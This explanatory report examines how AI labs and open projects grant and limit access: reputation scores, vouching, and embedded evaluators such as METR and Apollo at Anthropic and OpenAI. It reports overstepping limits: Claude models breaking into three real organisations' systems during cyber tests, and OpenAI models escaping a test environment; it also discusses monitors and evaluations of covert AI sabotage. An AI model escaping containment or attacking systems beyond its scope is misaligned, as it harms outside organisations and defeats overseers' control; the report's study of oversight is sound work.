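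Expiry dates do little to stop an intruder who gets in on the first day, as seems to have happened in the reported breach of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly by using leaked information to guess where the model was. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. If the report is right, Anthropic needed to spot unusual use quickly and close every route the group had found, including any that did not depend on the contractor's login.

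### Suspending evaluations in 2026

An organisation may also have to withdraw access from people who meant no harm. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations of its models, including those run with outside partners. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains the decision. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, so Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour.

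It found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The security firm Irregular had built the test environments, in which a model had to attack a fictional target. In the instructions, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did, and neither had noticed.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Irregular's environments had therefore appeared safe for about half a year. But Anthropic had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts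 after the event, so the lack of detected incidents was weak evidence that the environments were safe.

The suspension covered every outside partner that was testing the cyber abilities of unreleased models. This cost evaluators time even if they had done nothing wrong, but it was reasonable while Anthropic did not know how far the problem extended. By 31 August, less than six weeks later, external evaluations had resumed under new conditions, which Anthropic also applies to its own tests:

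- By default, the test environment has no connection except to the model's interface, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the run, the partner has the model look for a way out under close human supervision, and checks that the task has a solution.
- The prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. It has to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet.
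- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes beyond the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

These conditions address the known causes, so they are a better basis for restoring access than a fixed waiting period. Their main weakness is that the partner carries out most of the checks, even though the original fault was a misunderstanding between partner and developer. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on the firms it relies on. The most useful check would be for one of its own engineers to also test each partner's environment before the first run.

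## Reputation scores and vouching

During probation, an organisation judges a contributor by its own reviews of their work. It may have reviewed only a few tasks, while other projects may have reviewed dozens. A reputation system pools these reviews.

### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn reports about someone into a number. If a contributor has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, the score is:

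(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The result estimates the chance that the contributor's next piece of work will be good. A newcomer with no reports scores 0.5. The added 1 and 2 keep a short record from counting for too much, so a single good report gives a score of 0.67 rather than 1.

To pool reports from several observers, the organisation adds up the good reports and the bad reports separately. If it has seen two good tasks itself, it gives the contributor a score of 0.75. If other projects report another seven good tasks and one bad one, the total is nine good and one bad, and the score is 0.83. The new score is only slightly higher, but it is based on ten tasks instead of two. The reports have to be independent. If three projects have all copied one maintainer's opinion, the organisation should count it once.

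The score alone does not show how much evidence it is based on. A newcomer and a contributor with ten good and ten bad reports both score 0.5, so the organisation should also look at the number of reports.

Jøsang and Ismail also let reports about important tasks count for more than reports about trivial ones, which stops people from building a reputation by correcting spelling mistakes. Reports can also carry more weight if the person making them has a good reputation. By their formula, a good report counts almost fully if it comes from someone with a thousand good reports and no bad ones, half if it comes from someone with three good reports and no bad ones, and not at all if it comes from someone with no record.

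Old reports should count for less because people change and accounts change owners. Jøsang and Ismail's system uses a forgetting factor, a number such as 0.9, and multiplies the existing totals by it before adding each new report. The table shows the effect on a contributor who receives 25 good reports and then only bad ones.

| Reports so far | Score without forgetting | Score with a factor of 0.9 |
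|---|---|---|
| 25 good | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 25 good, then 5 bad | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 25 good, then 25 bad | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Forgetting has two drawbacks. With a factor of 0.9, even a perfect record cannot score above about 0.92. Bad reports also lose weight over time, and after 22 further reports, one counts for about a tenth of what it did originally. That seems reasonable for careless work but not for deliberate sabotage, which an organisation should record separately and keep on file.

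### EigenTrust

A system that gives more weight to reports from reputable people must first decide who is reputable. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, start with a few people known to be trustworthy and follow the chain of recommendations from them. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from each other and some files are fake. The same calculation works for contributors who vouch for one another.

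1. Each participant rates the others. In a file-sharing network, the rating is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones, and a negative total counts as zero.
2. The system scales each participant's ratings so that they add up to 1. Nobody can then gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. Each participant's score flows to the people they rated, in proportion to the ratings.
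4. A fixed share of all the trust returns to the people trusted at the start.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, this took fewer than ten rounds.

The final scores satisfy this equation:

t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

Here *t* is the list of scores, *p* marks the people trusted at the start, and *a* is the share that returns to them. C is the table of scaled ratings, with a row for each person's ratings of the others. C′ is C with its rows and columns swapped, so each row shows who trusts a particular person.

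Imagine four people, with *a* set to 0.2. A is the only one with trust at the start and vouches only for B. B splits his trust equally between A and C. C and D are working together and vouch only for each other. The equation then becomes four smaller ones:

- A = 0.2 + 0.8 × B/2
- B = 0.8 × A
- C = 0.8 × (B/2 + D)
- D = 0.8 × C

The first two give A about 0.29 and B about 0.24. The other two then give C 0.26 and D 0.21. The first row of the table shows this result, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

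| Case | A | B | C | D | Share held by C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B splits his trust equally | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 47% |
| B gives C only a tenth of his trust | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 15% |
| B vouches only for A | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B splits his trust equally, but *a* is 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |

B's one careless vouch gives C and D 47 per cent of all trust, and C ends up with a higher score than B. C and D keep passing the trust back and forth, and only a fifth of it returns to A in each round, so the 0.09 that B passes to C builds up to 0.47.

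False identities would not increase that total. If C and D created a hundred more accounts that vouched only for members of their group, the whole group would still hold 47 per cent. EigenTrust is therefore much harder to cheat with a Sybil attack than a system that counts votes. An attacker needs a vouch from someone like B, and can use false identities to put pressure on him, as apparently happened to the maintainer of xz-utils.

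A higher value of *a* weakens the colluding pair but gives more power to the people trusted at the start. If one of those people is dishonest, the method fails, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers.

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations. When 40 per cent of participants were malicious and vouched only for each other, about 87 per cent of downloads were fakes without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest participants who had passed on bad files by mistake.

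Attackers did better when they also supplied good files. In another simulation, malicious participants who supplied good files half the time raised the share of fakes to 28 per cent. Attackers could also use "spies", who supplied only good files and vouched for partners who supplied only fakes. Attackers with spies had to supply about 400 good files to get 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with more than 1,000 without them.

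The simulations assume that people soon notice a fake file and give its supplier a bad rating. A poisoned training document could go unnoticed for months, during which its supplier would collect good ratings. EigenTrust would therefore probably work less well for training data than it did in the simulations.

### Vouching among software developers

Open-source projects have begun to use a simpler method that uses no score. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer, launched Vouch in February 2026 in response to what Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, called a "deluge of worthless AI-generated" contributions. Writing a plausible change to a program used to take enough effort to deter most people who did not understand the code, but AI tools now write one in minutes.

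Hashimoto's documentation for *Vouch* sets out the rules as of March 2026. A maintainer vouches for someone by writing a short comment on the project's site, and the software adds that person's name to a text file. The software can automatically close any pull request (a proposed change to the code) from anyone not on the list. A maintainer can also block someone by denouncing them. Each project's maintainers decide whom to vouch for and what vouched people may do, and maintainers who find the rule too strict can block only the people they have denounced.

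Projects can also import each other's lists, so that someone vouched for in one is automatically accepted in another. This saves time, but an imported vouch counts as much as a local one, unlike in EigenTrust, where trust weakens as it passes from person to person. One careless maintainer could therefore let someone into every project that imports the list. A mistaken or spiteful denunciation could spread in the same way.

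A bad vouch should do little damage if it only lets someone propose changes, because a maintainer still has to review them. It would do much more if a project used the same list to decide who could start training runs. Hashimoto calls the system experimental, and his documentation contains no figures on how many poor contributions it stops or how many good contributors it deters.

Linux kernel developers vouch for each other's identities. They sign code and messages with PGP keys, which let others check who sent something and whether anyone has altered it. This helps protect the integrity of the code (Ryabitsev, *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*). To join the kernel's "web of trust", a developer needs two other kernel developers to sign their key (LF Decentralized Trust, *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*). Debian's developers also have a shared collection of keys, and hold parties where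 they sign each other's. According to a message quoted in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG* (Funk, 2025), many cryptographers consider these parties ridiculous.

A signature on a key shows only that someone believes the key belongs to a particular person, not that the person writes good code or means well. The kernel's system also requires a public list of who has signed whose key, which exposes relationships that some developers would rather keep private. Ryabitsev maintains all the keys by hand, which would be hard for most other projects to copy.

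LF Decentralized Trust, part of the Linux Foundation, is working on a replacement. Developers would use software to exchange digital credentials confirming that they know each other, and a community could issue one membership credential to each real person. Cryptography would let developers prove that they hold such a credential without revealing who they are. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) proposed the system to Linux developers on 7 October 2026 and described it as ready for the kernel to adopt. Reed's and Gore's organisations are helping to build it, so independent tests would be useful.

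The xz-utils attack was one reason for the project. The new credentials would make it harder to invent a developer, but they would not stop a government from sending a real person. They could also make vouching too easy. At a one-day event in February 2026, 200 people used an app based on this design to make more than 650 connections. Many of them had presumably just met, so their connections were weak evidence of trust.

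The admission rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish rely on documents, qualifications and individual review, and do not include a numerical reputation score. Either company could still use a score internally, but a programme has less need for one when it has few enough applicants for staff to review each one. A score is more useful to an open project that receives work from hundreds of strangers and has no staff to vet them.

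### Ways to cheat and what it costs to stop them

EigenTrust's defence against false identities has a gap. Newcomers start with a score of zero, so Kamvar and colleagues reserve a 10 per cent chance of selection for people with that score. An attacker can fill this group with thousands of accounts, supply one fake file from each and then abandon it, so that honest newcomers are hardly ever selected. The remedy is to make accounts harder to create. Kamvar and colleagues suggested a puzzle that computers could not solve, such as reading distorted text, but AI models can now read such text. An identity check or a deposit would work better, though it would exclude some honest people who lack documents or money.

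People can also escape a bad record by opening a new account. If a project requires a beta score of 0.9, a newcomer needs eight good reports in a row, while a contributor with one bad report needs 17 good ones in total. A contributor with one bad report and fewer than nine good ones would therefore reach 0.9 faster by starting again. Giving newcomers a lower starting score reduces this incentive, but honest newcomers then have to wait longer too. Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody can change identity, which leaves the problem unsolved. Tying each account to a verified person comes closest to making that assumption true, but contributors lose some privacy.

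Collusion can work even when every account belongs to a real person. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

One defence is to give less weight to reciprocal praise. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the recognition an account receives it reciprocates, and how much comes from outside its research community. But honest experts in a small field review each other's work because few others can, so a project that applied this rule strictly would penalise them too.

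The same proposal makes reputation non-transferable to stop people from selling it. A project can refuse to move a score between accounts, but it is much harder to stop someone from selling the account and its password. The project could ask for proof of identity again before granting any sensitive permission, but this takes time and may lock out an honest contributor who has lost their documents or security key. Dropping old reports from the score also limits what a buyer gets, but only once the buyer's own conduct starts to affect it.

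Some records are false from the beginning. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), which classifies abuse on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes projects that list well-known developers as co-authors of changes they did not make. GitHub lets a project's owner credit someone by adding their email address, without telling them. A project can ignore credits that lack the named person's digital signature, but it would then also ignore genuine work by people who don't sign their work.

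A genuine record can also mislead a project that takes skill as proof of honesty. No score can identify an attacker who has not yet done anything wrong, and a score can stay high even after an attack. A contributor with 99 good changes and one backdoor has a beta score of 0.98. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in EigenTrust, which offers no protection against someone who sends a virus with every hundredth file. An average suits frequent, minor faults, but a single serious act can matter more than all the good work before it. A project can keep separate scores for different kinds of work and suspend access at any sign of sabotage. However, each separate score will rest on fewer reports, and automatic suspension will make a false accusation more harmful.

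Most of these remedies make it harder for newcomers to get started. When Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network that always chose the participant with the highest score, the leader kept gaining work and trust, while newcomers could not build a record. Choosing participants at random in proportion to their scores shared the work much more evenly and stopped fakes just as well. Open projects that shut out newcomers also lose useful work. In its review of earlier research, *You can contribute if you* (2026) notes that many open projects depend partly on casual and one-time contributors.

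A project can also judge newcomers by their contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed maintainers about what makes a newcomer's AI-written contribution credible. A professional response to initial feedback was highly or extremely influential for 82.4 per cent of them, evidence of testing for 81.2 per cent, and an active GitHub profile for only 23.4 per cent. These are opinions about whether a contribution deserves a review, and a skilled attacker would also respond professionally and test the code. But they suggest that a project can let strangers propose changes without first requiring a reputation, and use scores and vouches only for decisions about wider access.

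## Outside evaluators inside proprietary laboratories

A proprietary laboratory works with only a few outside evaluators, so it can judge each evaluator on a series of assignments instead of a score, and widen the evaluator's access after each assignment. This resembles a researcher's probation, except that the evaluator is assessing the laboratory that controls its access.

### How METR's access to Anthropic widened

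METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and its early work with laboratories was informal. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage in which METR described pilot tests of unreleased models at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and argued that evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access.

For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR had access to unredacted documents and interviewed staff. METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers could see which conclusions they had to take on trust. But Anthropic had written the argument under review, and METR relied largely on documents that Anthropic had chosen to share.

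METR reviewed four more of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, by November 2026. The one unfavourable review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought that a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access, which is some evidence that a laboratory will tolerate criticism. By then, however, Anthropic had publicly promised to admit evaluators, and dropping the one that had just criticised it would have looked bad.

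METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a different exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and developers often hide it or show users only a summary. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm, so it looked for means, motive and opportunity. This time METR made its own assessment instead of checking a company's.

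According to METR's account, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise, so readers of the public version knew roughly how much was missing.

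METR staff have also spent short periods testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found weaknesses at both companies.

The employee-like access that six METR staff received at Anthropic in October 2026 goes much further. Reuters reported that it is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. In the earlier reviews, METR had to know what to ask for. Researchers who can search internal systems and talk to staff may find evidence that nobody thought to offer.

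### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is still developing its three tiers of access for evaluators. The table follows Reuters' account.

| Tier | Information | Publication | Redactions | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can hold back anything, since it has to approve the report | SecureBio |
| Second | More than in the first tier | No approval needed | Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly | Nobody named |
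| Third | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier | Narrowly defined, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly | METR |

Anthropic also works with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Faculty's planned work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. In September Anthropic called Faculty its first embedded evaluator, although they had not yet agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Reuters does not assign Faculty to a tier, but Anthropic says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

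SecureBio is on probation, much like a new contributor to a training pipeline. Its task is narrow, and Anthropic sees the work before anyone else does. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. After that review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights.

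Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a working relationship. The company has a reasonable case for starting this way, because a newcomer is more likely to misread an internal document, and a careless report on biological weapons could be dangerous.

Probation works less well for an evaluator than for a programmer. A code reviewer usually wants to find faults in the programmer's work, but Anthropic is the subject of SecureBio's review and also decides whether to promote SecureBio. If SecureBio stayed in the first tier, outsiders could not easily tell whether its work had been poor or merely unwelcome. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and choosing ones that do not depend on SecureBio's findings, such as protecting confidential material,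 correcting factual errors and meeting deadlines.

### What METR still cannot see or publish

METR's access at Anthropic has several limits:

- METR cannot see customer data.
- It cannot see legally privileged information, such as advice from Anthropic's lawyers.
- It cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models.
- It has to remove material from its publications if Anthropic makes a valid request under the agreed categories. UA.News lists the same three subjects as the categories, so this right may mainly cover things that METR comes across by accident.
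- It can explain and dispute a redaction in public, but it cannot reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but the exclusion of architecture could still affect those findings. For example, a model's architecture partly determines how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, which affects how far anyone can trust its chain of thought.

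The effect of redaction is clearest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was carried out under different terms that allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. The study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

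METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express notes that the names given for unreleased models were also substitutes.

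Because some of the evidence is redacted, readers can follow only part of METR's argument. Anthropic's scores on one index of ability had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but METR got figures between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable analytical choices, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The redacted evidence presumably helped METR settle on a figure of about two, and readers have to trust that METR used it sensibly.

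Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it does not show how Anthropic will apply its narrower redaction rights to them.

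McCandlish's argument is plausible for details that work as a recipe, but it also suits the company's commercial interests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to make more evidence public. The science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature to have settled methods, so an evaluator cannot check a laboratory against an accepted standard. Other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what the standard should be. Where publication really would be dangerous, a laboratory could at least show the evidence to a second evaluator with a different outlook.

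Even with redactions, an evaluator with access can correct the public record. METR read both the private and the public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI in the public version but said it was less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

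In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator with access to only the public version could not have known that it understated the acceleration.

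### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a commitment from Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors.

OpenAI lists the resources it may share as checkpoints, source code, training data, test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. But each assessor gets only what its own evaluation needs, according to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This follows the principle of least privilege, whereas Altman had promised something closer to an employee's general access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for each organisation at length and is the source for most of the table.

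| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records. Two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success | One run only, but METR sets its own priorities within it. A broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
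| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027. No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Goodfire's assignment is the furthest from an audit. thezvi compares it to contract work and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may do very useful research for OpenAI, but it is not an independent check in the same sense as the others.

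Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects the conclusion. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

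Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain these conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. The right gives Apollo no more evidence, but makes it harder for OpenAI to present a limited study as a thorough one.

Critics mainly object to the limits on assessors' access to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo has a list of approved employees and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it.

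That last rule could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, because anyone who believes the company is hiding a problem would have to notify the company before explaining it to the evaluator. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration. Fair or not, the dismissals may make other staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

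Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the assessors themselves have published most of these terms. thezvi also points out that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

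OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and will share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a procedure for confirming what assessors learn informally.

The lack of standards helps explain why the four agreements differ so much. It explains less well why they fall short of Altman's promise, because Anthropic also lacked standards when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's better argument is that these are first agreements. The pilots will look like a trial period if the follow-up work in 2027 has a wider scope and lets evaluators talk more freely with staff, but if the present terms are repeated, the critics will have been right that OpenAI has retreated from the promise.

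Apollo Research has not viewed the pilot favourably. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), it argued that evaluators needed the same access as an employee. It pointed out that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI limited Apollo's work to "one part of one model's training", according to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

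### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, in which companies promised independent evaluation, but none of them appears to have announced an embedded programme by early December 2026. Google and Meta did let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought for the Frontier Risk Report. Google DeepMind also ran the double-blind pilot, which gave evaluators only black-box access, though it protected their questions.

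Less is public about xAI. METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the companies that have provided access and tokens for METR's work, but xAI did not take part in the four-company exercise. Outsiders therefore learn about these three companies from occasional tests of particular models, which give evaluators little chance to see how a company behaves when nobody is assessing it.

### Reading evidence, running experiments and holding weights

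The announced arrangements for "employee-level access" mostly let evaluators read evidence and test models. Evaluators can do both without changing a training run or possessing a model's weights, although the term can suggest that they may do whatever an engineer can.

| Kind of access | Who has received it |
|---|---|
| Reading internal documents, data and records | METR at Anthropic, broadly; OpenAI's assessors, for selected material |
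| Testing unreleased models or checkpoints | METR at four companies in early 2026; Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
| Analysing a model's internals | Goodfire at OpenAI |
| Changing the training of a model that the company will release | No announced case |
| Taking away a copy of a closed model's weights | No announced case |

Evaluators who read a company's internal material can learn what the company already knows, including things it would rather not publish, but they have to run experiments to answer questions that nobody there has investigated. ARC recognised this when it tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023, saying in a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it could not reliably judge the released model's risky abilities until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning.

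In October 2026, METR said, as quoted by Mother Jones, that independent experiments would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. With that access, an evaluator could retrain a model without one part of the data and see whether a bad behaviour disappeared. Reading the training records might suggest that the data caused the behaviour but could not confirm it.

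Apollo and Transluce receive tools and computing power for their own tests, and METR can conduct experiments to draw out bad behaviour in the run it is studying. At Anthropic, METR has roughly the same systems access as the internal risk teams, so it may be able to run some of the same experiments. An evaluator could do nearly all such work on a separate copy of the model, so it would not need write access to the one customers use.

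Evaluators also have little reason to hold the weights. A copy would make them more independent of the developer, but it would also make them a target for thieves, and few non-profits could protect a leading model's weights as well as its developer can. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

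### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Even thezvi, who is critical of OpenAI's terms, considers all four of its assessors good picks. The practice still raises concerns about who gets left out and what the chosen evaluators have to lose. A company might never invite its harshest competent critic, and nobody outside would know whether it had considered doing so.

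Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for Faculty's evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its announcement and said that pooled or government funding would be better. A shared fund would help if someone other than the companies allocated the money, since no single developer could then reward a friendly evaluator with another contract.

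METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free tokens. For the acceleration study, it used them mostly to analyse data. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably buy tokens if a company stopped supplying them. It could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records, which only the developer can provide.

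The power to end an arrangement is at least as important as payment, because both companies' programmes are voluntary and a company that disliked a report could decline to renew its agreement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made this point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, saying evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

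After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They said this worry had influenced their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting their report, though OpenAI did not have to threaten them for this to happen. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to laboratories and be protected from retaliation.

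The companies and the evaluators have argued most over publication. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI said that assessors should have editorial independence. But Reuters' sources said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some of them.

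Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved approval rights only for new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Since a company may treat almost anything unpublished as confidential, such a clause could give it nearly as much control as an explicit veto.

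The companies have a legitimate fear that an embedded evaluator might take their methods to a rival. Two of the measures under discussion to prevent this were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Observers would make private interviews almost impossible. The ban would be more acceptable if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose an evaluator that can compare them.

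On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access. Reuters quotes METR as saying that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides much of the openness that METR asked for, but its rule about unapproved employees falls well short of allowing private interviews.

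### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Both kinds of inspector see confidential records and get to know an institution over time. But bank inspectors work for a public authority, and the bank cannot choose or remove them.

In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to the comparison because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Others welcome the arrangement without this reservation. John Strand, who owns another security firm, hopes it will become standard.

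METR's acceleration study took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, six people working full time would need less than five weeks per study and could complete perhaps ten a year. That would be a large increase in outside scrutiny, but each study would answer only a few questions about one company.

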